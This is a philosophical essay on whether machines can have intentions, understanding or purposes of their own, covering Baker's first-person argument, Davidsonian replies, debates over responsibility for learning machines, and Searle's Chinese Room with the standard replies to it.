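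Q shows only that a machine can misuse the word "I". A small child who calls herself "you", because everyone else does, also misuses a pronoun, but when she is hungry, she knows that she is the one who is hungry. Baker needs to show that nothing inside a machine could work as Smith's "I" does, whatever the machine prints.

Suppose a warehouse robot goes to the charger when its own battery gauge reads low. It also receives a bulletin listing every robot's state by number, but it has not been told that it is number seven. If its gauge sticks and the bulletin lists number seven as nearly flat, the robot goes on stacking boxes. If its gauge reads low, it goes to charge, whatever the bulletin lists for number seven. The robot is in something like the farmer's position. Baker claims that we never need to describe a computer as believing that "it itself" is in some state, because a description using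 its name would do just as well. She compares computers to self-defrosting refrigerators, for which defrosting oneself is no different from defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be oneself. For the warehouse robot there is such a difference, and it affects what the robot does.

Baker might reply that the gauge reading isn't a belief, but she has agreed to give machines the benefit of the doubt about content. A better reply is that the robot has no concept of itself, which is surely true. But this reply works only if premise 2 means that intending requires a *concept* of oneself, and the story of J. Johnson doesn't establish that. It shows only that thinking about someone who is in fact oneself is not enough.

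Baker argues that if premises 2 and 3 are both true, a computer can never have "a will of its own". On her view, it cannot lie, since lying involves an intent to deceive, and it cannot try to avoid mistakes. It cannot be malevolent, because it has no intentions and therefore no wicked ones. It also cannot assert, ask or promise anything, since these are all intentional actions.

### Does intending require a concept of oneself?

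Don Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, notes that Baker's title makes a stronger claim than her stated conclusion. Machines might lack a first-person perspective today and have one in ten years, so to show that computers *can't* act, she needs the premise that machines necessarily lack one. Berkich supplies the steps to that premise: a machine is something people have designed and programmed, such a thing works only by applying rules to discrete items of input, and nothing that works only in this way is self-conscious. He also limits the conclusion to what he calls original agency, by analogy with original intentionality, so a machine could still have agency derived from its designer's.

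Berkich, who counts Baker among his mentors, replies that Baker sets too high a standard for what counts as an intention and underestimates what a program can do. He does not claim that robots are self-conscious, and he thinks it would be daft at present for a roboticist to say that there is something it is like to be her robot.

For a less demanding account of intention he turns to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On Berkich's version of this account, a person does one thing with the intention of doing another if and only if three conditions hold:

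1. She has a favourable attitude towards doing the second thing.
2. She believes that by doing the first she will do the second.
3. This attitude and this belief cause her to do the first thing, and cause it in the right way.

A woman who flips a switch intending to light the room wants to light it, believes that flipping the switch will do so, and flips it because of that desire and belief. The desire and belief must also lead to the action "in the right way", which excludes flukes. Berkich mentions a man who boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without the man noticing. His desire and belief made him board, but he reaches England only by accident.

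None of the three conditions mentions "I". Baker could answer that the second does so implicitly, because the woman has to believe that *she herself* will light the room. Berkich replies that this belief can be read in two ways. On the *de dicto* reading, which concerns the content as the believer would put it, she has to think "by flipping this I will light the room", which requires self-consciousness. On the *de re* reading, her belief only has to be about a certain individual, who is in fact her. Berkich holds that a *de re* belief requires at most that a thing represent itself, which a machine could do without being self-conscious.

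The farmer in Vermont shows that the *de re* reading is too weak as it stands. He believes, of a man who is in fact himself, that this man will save his company by signing the document. He would like the company to survive, but the belief gives him no reason to sign, and he does not. Berkich can point out that Davidson's third condition is not met, since the farmer's attitudes do not cause him to do anything. That is true, but it raises the question of what would make the belief lead him to act. It would need to be connected with his own action in something like the way the robot's gauge is connected with its trip to the charger. This is more than a belief about someone who happens to be oneself, but it still seems to be less than a concept of oneself.

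Berkich also argues that Baker's account would demand too much of people. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before he climbed, he would lose precious seconds and probably his life. This objection may be less damaging than it looks, because Baker doesn't require Thog to rehearse a sentence. On Castañeda's model the intention is a disposition, which Thog can have while he is climbing. The example is more useful as a reminder that people often act intentionally without reflecting on themselves.

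Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, so he is unlikely to have thought that robots could have them. Berkich admits that it would take a further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and favourable attitudes at all. His reply therefore removes Baker's special obstacle to machine intentions but does not affect the syntax argument.

### The wind-up car

Berkich's other reply begins with a toy car. A child winds it up and fits a small plastic disk over a spindle in the middle. As the disk turns, a lever drops into notches around its edge and turns the wheels, so each pattern of notches sends the car along a different route. Berkich thinks that Baker's argument treats every machine as a more complicated version of this car. On this view, the programmer's instructions fix the machine's behaviour as the notches fix the car's route, and the machine has only the information the programmer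 gave it.

Berkich describes several ways in which real machines differ from the toy car. A machine with sensors gets information about its surroundings that nobody supplied in advance, as if the car had an echo-locator and cut new notches in its disk when it met an obstacle. A learning machine, as Turing proposed, can improve by trial and error, as if the car had a destination and adjusted its notches depending on whether it was getting closer. Programmers can also let programs evolve by copying them with small mutations and discarding the failures. They may end up with a program that works without understanding how it does so. Finally, a program can write other programs, like a disk that makes disks. Berkich says that in a real sense nobody is the programmer of the resulting programs.

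Berkich's best example is a pair of rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, that NASA sent to Mars. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers worked out the route on the spot by making maps and comparing possible paths for obstacles and slopes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and thinks it comes closer to fitting Davidson's account.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a machine knows only what its programmer knew, but it is less clear that Baker thinks so. She claimed that no amount of third-person information leads to "I", whether it comes from a programmer or, as in the farmer's case, from a newspaper. A rover's camera might give it many new facts about the vehicle casting a shadow on the sand, but the rover could not learn from them that it is that vehicle.

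*Baker's Argument*, a set of course notes that follows the same reconstruction, states the objection better. Baker asks whether a programmer could write a first-person perspective, when the question should be whether such a perspective is computable, meaning that it could result from a series of small, precise procedures. A perspective nobody had written might still arise when a machine ran. The notes concede that nobody knows how to settle this question, or even has a clear idea of what a first-person perspective is. They allow Baker a presumption in her favour, since the question belongs with the apparently intractable problem of machine consciousness, but that is much weaker than the claim that a computer can never have a will of its own.

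### Dogs and persons

Baker's account of intention is also hard to accept when applied to animals. In 1981 she allowed that dogs do things intentionally in some sense, and that chimpanzees trained to recognise themselves may have a rudimentary self-consciousness. But she thought that neither could entertain propositions, so neither could form the thoughts that full agency requires. Yet a dog that digs where it buried a bone seems to be doing more than a self-defrosting refrigerator does.

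Berkich reports that Baker's later work, in two papers and a book from 2013, distinguishes a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog wants a bone, the bone is over there, so the dog digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself, because it is automatically at the centre of its world. Human infants also have this rudimentary perspective. Only persons have the robust one, which includes the ability to think of oneself as oneself. Baker pairs this with a distinction between kinds of agency. A being with a rudimentary perspective, such as a dog, can be a minimal agent, which acts without reflecting. Rational agents can also reflect on what they do, and moral agents are responsible for it.

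This is a concession that premise 2 of the 1981 argument was too strong. If a dog can act without a concept of itself, lacking that concept does not show that a machine cannot act. The argument now supports only the claim that a machine without a robust perspective cannot reflect on its reasons as a person does. Berkich thinks this may be just enough to ground minimal agency in machines. He complains that Baker never explains how a minimal agent comes to have a robust perspective, although every child makes that change in the normal course of growing up.

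But the dog also *wants* the bone. Having a point of view from which to look for something is not the same as wanting it, and Baker does not say that any machine wants anything. The warehouse robot acts from its own position in the warehouse, but we can't tell from that alone whether it wants to be charged.

Baker did give up one possible reason for denying that a computer can act on its own intentions. In a 2008 paper, which Berkich also quotes, she argues that artefacts are not deficient merely because people make them for a purpose. She expects the line between artefacts and natural objects to blur, and mentions computer programs that mutate and compete like organisms, rats with electrodes that steer their movements, and viruses engineered to kill cancer cells. Her argument is about what kinds of things exist, not about minds, and a corkscrew can be as real as a pebble without having intentions.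 Still, on this view a robot isn't a lesser kind of thing merely because someone made it.

### Goals that people set

Philosophers who work on computer ethics have usually approached the question by asking whom we should blame when a machine does harm. Many suspect that talk of machine agency lets people escape the blame.

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson finds that the behaviour of computers meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency. The condition they fail concerns the mind. She says that computers have no mental states, and that even if we could construe them as having some, they would have no "intendings to act", because these arise from an agent's freedom. A naturalist will ask why a mechanism could not be free in whatever sense people are. Johnson still distinguishes computers from natural objects such as rocks and rivers, because designers and users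 have given computers intentionality. She therefore considers them part of morality, as components of human action.

In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) defend a related view against the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders had proposed describing people and machines at a level abstract enough to leave out the human mind. At that level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, operates on its own and adapts to experience. Johnson and Miller reply that, however we describe computer systems, they are "always tethered" to human beings.

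In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) call a program autonomous if its course of action is established as it runs, without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help, but its programmer has already fixed every step. A program that buys shares in the best company available counts as autonomous because its choice depends on market data, and if two companies tie, it might pick one at random instead of asking its owner. Johnson and Verdicchio deny that this is anything like human autonomy, and they think that people who confuse the two begin to fear machines with interests of their own.

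They also argue that a machine's unpredictability has limits. Nobody knows exactly where a robot vacuum cleaner will go next, but it won't climb the walls, because it has no parts for climbing. A chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter learned racial slurs from its users, but it did not learn to use internet banking. This account is reasonable for those machines, but it is much less reassuring about a program that can write and run new programs on a networked computer, because it can then do almost anything a computer can.

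Goals matter more to the origin argument. Johnson and Verdicchio claim that one can always trace the drive behind a machine's operation back to a human designer's choice, even if several generations of machines have designed one another in between. Even if they are right about where the drive came from, it does not follow that the drive still belongs to the designer. The reporter who decides to interview an engineer can trace her decision back to her editor, but the decision is still hers.

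In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Elena Popa accepts that machines can act but denies that they have goals of their own. She uses a definition of minimal agency on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself, according to a goal or norm. Unlike Baker's definition, it doesn't require a point of view. Popa thinks that advanced AI systems meet the definition, but only because people have supplied the goal. A program that monitors a patient's mental health may learn for itself which remarks are warning signs and set itself subordinate goals, but its overall goal of getting the patient to seek help comes from its designers. For animals, Popa points to the goals of survival and reproduction, which nobody set for them.

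If human goals are part of what makes a machine an agent, as she holds, then the chess program that arises by a factory fault is not an agent, while the identical one from the shop is, although they play the same moves for the same internal reasons. This is odd, but she could accept it, because she wants a concept of agency that helps us assign responsibility. The two programs would then differ in whether human goals shaped them, which doesn't settle whether either has a want of its own.

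Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, comes closest to the idea that machines extend their makers' will. He treats AI as a process through which people extend their own agency, rejecting the views that it is just a tool or that it resembles a person. In his account, an AI system always receives its purposes "heteronomously", from human beings who set purposes for themselves. Noller includes more people than the designers, because neural networks learn from large collections of human language, which carry the purposes of everyone who contributed to them. This makes it harder to say whose will a given machine extends. The people who wrote those texts often disagreed with one another, most of them never heard of the machine, and its designers read only a tiny part of what they wrote. If the machine extends the agency of all these people, it is not an extension of its designer's will in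 the sense the origin argument requires.

### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a robot dog, Sony's AIBO, that learns by experiment that galloping makes its battery last longer. It then gallops around a flat, collides with a small child and injures him. Matthias argued that nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody can justly be held responsible, and he called the result a responsibility gap.

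Baker's 1981 argument implies that the robot is not to blame, since it intended nothing, but leaves open who is. Johnson and Verdicchio blame the designers, who gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, and should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. The designers knew they were releasing a robot that would learn new ways of moving in homes with children, even if, as Matthias points out, they didn't know it would gallop. A person can be responsible for taking a risk without having foreseen the particular accident. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the people who release such a machine, not the machine itself, are responsible for the consequences.

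Popa reaches a similar conclusion by considering goals. A toy robot that learns to run about may serve its purpose of entertaining the child, but it violates a further norm, that toys should be safe. People often cannot reconstruct how a learning system reached a decision, but they can still ask what the system was for and which norms its designers should have respected. In Popa's view, if the mental-health program wrongly concludes that a patient is recovering, the fault may lie with its designers and programmers, the doctor who thought it suitable for this patient, and the institutions that approved it. She reports that Johnson and Verdicchio later made a similar division, in which designers, users and the machine all contribute to what happens but only human beings are responsible for it.

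Noller, too, holds that responsibility stays with people, and that it covers both the data and the training. He rejects theories on which humans and machines share it. This raises the question of how much responsibility falls on someone who wrote a few sentences that ended up in the data. The people who chose to train and use the system are presumably far more responsible, but if so, their responsibility depends on what they chose to do rather than on whose purposes the machine reflects.

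Other philosophers think that a computer could be a moral agent. Drawing on an account of action like Davidson's, they argue that if a computer's internal states are about the people it affects, and those states cause its behaviour as reasons do, then it acts for reasons of its own, even if it isn't conscious. On this view, a computer can have its own reasons even though a programmer wrote its first instructions, just as children can even though they get their genes and early lessons from their parents. If the robot dog had a state that represented the child as being in its path, and kept galloping to save power, its action could be wrong. This would not mean that we could wrong the robot, since a thing can act on reasons without having any welfare. The argument depends on a computer's states being about people without an interpreter, which proponents of the syntax argument deny is possible.

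Even if such a computer were possible, its makers would not be free of blame. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, argue that the designer of a learning agent keeps a strong moral responsibility for it, even if the agent meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Human cases also suggest that responsibility can be shared. *Computers as Surrogate Agents* compares computers with people who act on behalf of clients, and raises the question of whether acting for a client absolves them. A lawyer who forges a document because her client wants her to win is not absolved. She intends the forgery herself, even though it serves her client's purpose, and both of them may be to blame.

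We can't infer that a machine has no intentions from the fact that its makers are responsible for what it does. If a man lets his dog run loose and it bites a postman, only the man is responsible, but the dog is the one that wanted to bite.

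## Can running a program make a machine understand anything?

The dog that bit the postman had a state about the postman. A computer that acted on reasons would also need states about things, and Searle argued that no program could supply them. In *Minds, brains, and programs* he attacks what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and believes things, and that the program explains how people do so. He has no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

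Searle takes his example from Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear the story aren't told whether he ate the hamburger, but they assume that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer by using a "script", a stock of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Believers in strong AI concluded that the computer understood the story.

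### The man and the rulebook

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says. So he imagines running a program like Schank's by hand on text in Chinese, a language he doesn't know at all.

1. He is alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes.
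3. He receives a third batch, with further rules that tell him which characters to hand back when he sees certain others.
4. He follows the rules and hands the characters out.

The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the man's responses answers. The man corresponds to a computer's processor, which carries out the program's instructions. The script corresponds to stored data, and any scratch paper he uses corresponds to working memory. The story and the questions are the input, and the answers are the output.

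Searle supposes that his answers in Chinese eventually become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also ask him about stories in English, and his answers in both languages look equally good to them, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything that a program could give him, so he infers that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

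Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thinks the computer's understanding, like his own understanding of Chinese, is zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this narrow argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
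2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

### What follows if Searle is right

The syntax argument is more general. Programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and syntax by itself is not enough for semantics, so running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind. Searle supports the third premise with the room, but according to SIUE's *Searle*, a philosophy lecture outline, he also treats it as a logical truth, because the same syntax can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. The three rules that fit both a chess game and a quarry are a small example of how rules alone do not determine what the symbols mean. The example leaves open whether the rules could determine it together with a machine's surroundings.

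Searle denies only that something could think *solely* because it was running the right program. He doesn't deny that machines, even man-made ones, could think. He even allows that a digital computer could think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because he supposes that we run any number of programs ourselves. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle also separates the question of whether the mind is a program from the question of whether a computer could simulate the brain, and his argument concerns only the first.

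In the abstract of *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle adds a condition on thinking machines. Anything able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, which he calls a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. This is trivial if it means only that the machine must have the power to produce intentionality. An electric motor, for example, has a petrol engine's power to move a car, but doesn't burn petrol. Searle accepts that different materials could share the brain's power, since he allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. But he also says that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, and this does not follow from anything about brains.

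His positive view, biological naturalism, is that brain processes cause mental states, which are as much a part of biology as photosynthesis or lactation. He points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or a simulated rainstorm to get them wet. He thinks people expect a simulation to understand only because they are secretly dualists, who suppose that the mind has no essential connection with the brain.

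Simulating a rainstorm doesn't produce rain, but a simulated filing system is a real filing system, because all that matters is that one can put things in and find them again. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) applies a general principle from the philosopher David Chalmers against Searle. The principle is that a simulation of something can be the real thing if being that sort of thing depends only on how the system is organised. Searle's argument works only if understanding is more like rain than like filing, which the rainstorm example doesn't show.

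Critics also argue that Searle's view makes it hard to explain why understanding evolved. Searle thinks a system could behave in every situation exactly as if it understood, without understanding anything. Natural selection works on behaviour, so it could not have favoured creatures that really understand over creatures that only seem to. Searle could answer that in animals the brain processes that produce the behaviour also produce the understanding, just as selection for hearts that pump blood also gave us hearts that make a sound. This answer is possible, but it makes understanding look like a by-product.

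### Could the whole system understand?

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They say he is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands it.

Searle answers in *Minds, brains, and programs* that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know that a certain Chinese word refers to hamburgers. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand either, since it is just a part of the man. He also finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man does not.

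This answer relies on the principle that if a man lacks an ability, no part of him can have it. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this. Part of a fielder's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the fielder could not solve them himself. Searle also cannot assume that a whole lacks whatever its parts lack, because he holds that a brain produces a mind although no single neuron has one.

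The philosopher David Cole goes further and considers what the room would say about itself. Schank's program answered a few questions about restaurants, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would not be Searle's. The room might say in Chinese that it grew up in Shanghai and had noodles for breakfast, while Searle, asked in English, says that he grew up in Denver and had toast. With more rules, the room might also answer in Korean as a third person, who denies knowing any Chinese. Cole infers that if running the program produces any understanding, it belongs to a mind distinct from Searle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. On this view, whether Searle understands Chinese is as irrelevant as whether a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's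 brain does.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. The idea does sound strange, and neither reply shows that anything in the room understands Chinese. Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system must understand, which is fair if their only reason is the quality of the answers. But Searle is offering a counterexample, so he has to describe a case in which the program runs and *nothing* comes to understand Chinese. From inside the room, he can report only that *he* doesn't understand it.

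Searle also argues that the systems reply proves too much. At some level of description a stomach processes information, so it too would understand something. A believer in strong AI can answer that only the right program produces understanding, and that stomachs don't run it. Searle responds that people could treat what goes into and comes out of a stomach as information if they liked. (He later developed this thought into the claim that syntax exists only relative to observers.)

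### Robots and water pipes

Another proposal is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and movable limbs. Defenders of this robot reply may accept that a computer in a sealed room could never learn what a hamburger is, but a robot could see one and pick it up.

Searle first observes that defenders of the robot reply have conceded his point, because they no longer claim that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

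The American philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle was right about programs but wrong about robots. A robot's symbols might be about the world if they had the right causal connections to it. In Searle's example the connections run through a man following instructions. That may be the wrong kind of connection, but this would not show that every kind is wrong. The man's ignorance is no better evidence about the robot than it was about the room. If the robot rampaged through Tokyo while Searle followed his rules inside it, he would not be guilty of the damage, because he would not be the one doing it.

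Searle is right that the robot reply abandons strong AI as he defined it. But this matters less than it seems, since many actual machines have sensors and motors. For those machines, the more important question is whether connections to the world could give their symbols meaning, which is the symbol grounding problem.

The brain-simulator reply changes the computer's program to one that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Searle thinks this is an odd suggestion from people who had claimed that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He answers it by replacing the man's papers with a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.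 In his view, the program copies the pattern of the neurons' firings but not their power to cause mental states.

Unlike the case against the room, the case against the pipes cannot rest on introspection. The man only turns valves, so the question is whether the waterworks understands anything, and we answer it by relying on a feeling that plumbing cannot think. In the early eighteenth century, Leibniz used a similar feeling against all mechanical accounts of the mind. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk around inside it, as in a mill, and said that one would find only parts pushing one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see nothing that looked like understanding either.

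A different story produces the opposite intuition. One of Otto's neurons fails, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one, which Searle operates by radio from his room by following a program. The rest of Otto's brain receives the same signals as before. As Otto's disease gets worse, Searle takes over more of the neurons, and Otto goes on talking as he always has. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who described a similar replacement by computer chips, said that on Searle's view Otto would eventually stop meaning anything by his words. Otto's understanding might fade gradually without contradiction, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any particular hair making him bald. But it is hard to believe that Otto could lose all his understanding without Otto or anyone else noticing.

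Nunes and Antunes object that Searle draws his conclusion about the whole system without specifying where the rules come from. They imagine a rulebook that records a complete simulation of someone who knows both English and Chinese, in which the man in the room looks up what that person would do next. If the simulated person is causally just like a real one, the man is only one part of a larger system that does understand. Searle would deny that a simulated person is causally like a real one, so the objection doesn't refute him. But it does correct the misleading picture of the rulebook as a kind of phrasebook. We have little idea what to expect of a system that followed rules able to sustain any conversation in Chinese.

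The combination reply imagines a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer in its skull simulating a whole human brain. Searle agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think that such a robot had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We credit apes and dogs with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. But once we learned that the robot's behaviour was due to a formal program, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

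Searle's reason is that the program would explain the behaviour without any mental states. But a complete account of a woman's neurons might explain everything she says without mentioning mental states, and nobody would conclude from this that she didn't understand English. Searle would reply that neurons cause understanding and programs don't. He may be right, but this is what he set out to prove. Learning that the robot runs a program gives us a reason to change our minds only if we already accept that a program cannot produce understanding.

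Searle thinks two other common replies miss the point. According to the other minds reply, behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand anything, so we should apply the same standard to computers. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. According to the many mansions reply, engineers may one day build devices with whatever causal powers understanding requires. He does not object to this, but he says it makes strong AI trivial by redefining it as whatever artificially produces minds.

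### Waving a magnet in the dark

Several critics attack Searle's premises directly. Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with him that neither the man in the room nor the room as a whole understands Chinese. They think that brains work by transforming patterns of activity across networks of neurons, not by following rules for symbols. But they deny that the room establishes a general principle about syntax. *Could a machine think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) compares it with a "luminous room", in which a sceptic waves a magnet about in the dark, sees no light and announces that he has refuted James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

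The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that electromagnetic waves that are too slow don't look like light to us, and he thinks Searle has similarly slowed down a computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding. A man running the program by hand with a pencil would take a very long time to answer even one question. Daniel Dennett considers speed essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot cope with its surroundings. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

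Even if speed is not what matters, the comparison shows that failing to notice understanding in an unfamiliar system is weak evidence that it isn't there. Searle can reply that a moving magnet has the physical power to produce electromagnetic waves, whereas formal properties, as he says in *Minds, brains, and programs*, have no causal powers except to produce the next stage of the program. Physicists also had good independent evidence for Maxwell's theory, and nobody has comparable evidence that computation produces understanding. So the luminous room gives us a reason to distrust the intuition that running a program produces no understanding, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

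### Recipes and cakes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers parodies the syntax argument by reasoning that recipes are purely syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake.

The parody's premises are about recipes, but its conclusion is about what happens in a kitchen. A recipe is text and has no texture, but a cook can follow it to make something that does. Similarly, as Dennett notes, a program on a shelf cannot do anything, not even add. When a computer runs a program, electrical states cause other electrical states, and we cannot tell from the program's text what these physical events can or cannot produce. The parody succeeds as a point of logic. Searle cannot conclude that running a program produces no meaning just because the program is purely formal.

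But Searle might also use the parody to repair his argument. A recipe specifies flour, which is part of why the cake is crumbly, but a program doesn't specify what its computer is made of. Searle could argue that all the things that run the same program, whether a chip, a man or an arrangement of pipes, share only a pattern of causes and effects, and that this pattern isn't enough for understanding. The parody is no objection to this version, because following the recipe's steps with sand would not make a cake.

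Chalmers rejects the repaired version as well. He thinks a mind, unlike a cake, depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another. If so, anything with the right pattern of interactions has a mind. He and Searle now disagree about what understanding is, and Searle cannot settle that by pointing out that programs are formal.

### Do programs have a toehold in semantics?

The British philosopher Margaret Boden denies premise 1, that programs are purely formal. She argues that a program is more than a pattern of marks because it makes a machine do things. She says these built-in consequences give the program "a toehold in semantics", and that this semantics is causal rather than a matter of what the symbols denote.

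The instruction "write N" makes the clerk with three rules write N. If we replace him with a machine, some pattern inside it makes it print N, and we can naturally take that pattern to mean that the machine should print N. The pattern works without anyone interpreting it. But its causal role within the machine does not settle whether N is a refusal to give up a queen or an order not to set off a blast. Boden speaks of a toehold, and thinks that a robot might have causal powers that let it refer to a hamburger, which would require more than the effects of its instructions on its own workings.

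Boden also objects to how Searle describes the man in the robot. She says people understand English and brains do not, even though people need brains to understand it. The man stands in for the robot's brain, so it is a mistake to look for the robot's understanding in him. This supports the systems reply, but again it does not show that the robot understands anything.

### Could enough syntax be semantics?

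The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2018) denies premise 3 in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*. He holds that a computer could understand a language if it had enough syntax of the right kind.

Let SYN be a set of symbols and SEM the set of things that give their meanings. The syntax of SYN consists of the properties of its members and the relations between them. The relations that pair each symbol with its meaning belong to neither set, which is why semantics looks like something additional to syntax. Now form a single set that contains the members of both:

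U = SYN ∪ SEM

The pairings are now relations between members of U, so they belong to its syntax. Rapaport concludes that semantics is a kind of syntax.

This explains how someone understands a word only if both sets are inside the person. Rapaport thinks they are, because we have direct access only to our own internal representations of outside objects. His example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of her hands while water poured over the other, and Keller realized that the word meant the cool stuff she was feeling. One group of neurons in her brain fired for the word and another for the water, and she learned to connect them. Rapaport thinks a computer could connect two sets of internal symbols in the same way.

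He also describes a program that works out the meaning of unfamiliar words. Given passages about King Arthur's court that contain the word "brachet", and stored facts (for example, that only hounds bay), it defined a brachet as a small, white, valuable dog that can bite, bay and hunt. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it as "a kind of hound which hunts by scent". The program did well, but it started with symbols such as "hound" and "bay", and a man in a room could carry out the same steps in Chinese without learning that he was dealing with a dog. Searle writes of such programs in *Minds, brains, and programs* that "all the computer has is more symbols".

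People do learn many words by connecting them with what they already know, as Rapaport says. It is less clear how that existing knowledge comes to be about anything. An obvious answer is that the firings in Keller's brain, for instance, were about water because water caused them. Rapaport accepts this causal link but doesn't think that understanding a language requires it, because the person who understands has no access to it. He grew up in New York without seeing a real rabbit, and the only content he had then was the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits.

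So Rapaport may be right that syntax is enough for understanding, if understanding a word means connecting it in the right way with one's other representations. But then a system could understand words in this sense even if nothing inside it settled what they were about. A defender of the syntax argument could accept that and say that premise 3 always concerned how words come to be about something.

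### Whose will does the room extend?

Searle doesn't mention the rulebook's author in any of his premises. Outside the formal argument, he suggests that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". He also says that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. But these remarks presuppose that the machine has no intentionality of its own, so they don't help to show it. They are also about users as much as designers. Somebody who bought a program from a stranger could interpret its output without knowing what the stranger had in mind.

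A distinction that Rapaport discusses helps show why the designer doesn't matter to the syntax argument. A program might have the form "do A" or the form "to accomplish goal G, do A". The same A can serve different goals. In an example of Fodor's, one computer uses an algorithm to play chess, and another uses the same algorithm to simulate the Six-Day War. The syntax argument is about A. If it is sound, A does not by itself give the symbols a meaning, whatever goal the programmer had in mind, and even if there was no programmer.

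Searle's conclusion therefore differs from Samuel's, which was that a machine's apparent intentions are really the programmer's. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese to lend him ten pounds and gets the reply, "I promise to pay you on Friday." The man who copied out the characters doesn't know they express a promise. The programmer may never have imagined this request, and certainly did not intend to lend anyone ten pounds. If Searle is right that nothing else in the room understands Chinese, nobody has made a promise. The characters still form a Chinese sentence, which gets its meaning from the people who speak the language, but they don't express any intention of the programmer's.

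The Chinese room may still serve its owner's purposes, as an automatic door serves a shopkeeper who wants to keep the heat in. In that sense, a machine without a mind extends somebody's will. But a guide dog also serves its owner's purposes, and it has wants of its own. So we cannot infer that a thing has no purposes of its own from the fact that it serves someone else's.

Searle holds that an artificial brain with the right causal powers would have thoughts of its own, even if its makers had designed it for a purpose. He therefore could not consistently argue that programmed machines lack understanding because they are designed.

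Refuting Searle would not refute the origin argument either. Someone could accept the systems reply, and so agree that the room understands Chinese, but still insist that it wants only what its makers built it to want.

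## Is a program really in the machine, or only in how people describe it?

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really does run a program. He gave up this assumption in 1990, arguing that a machine's physical properties alone don't make it follow formal rules, and that a thing computes only relative to somebody who treats its states as symbols. He presents this as separate from his earlier argument that formal rules don't give symbols a meaning, and says he should have seen the new argument ten years earlier.

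If he is right, computers depend on people even more than the origin argument claims. The machine would only be an object with changing voltages, some of which people find it useful to call 1 and others 0. The programmer would not have put any rules into it for it to follow.

### One device, two truth tables

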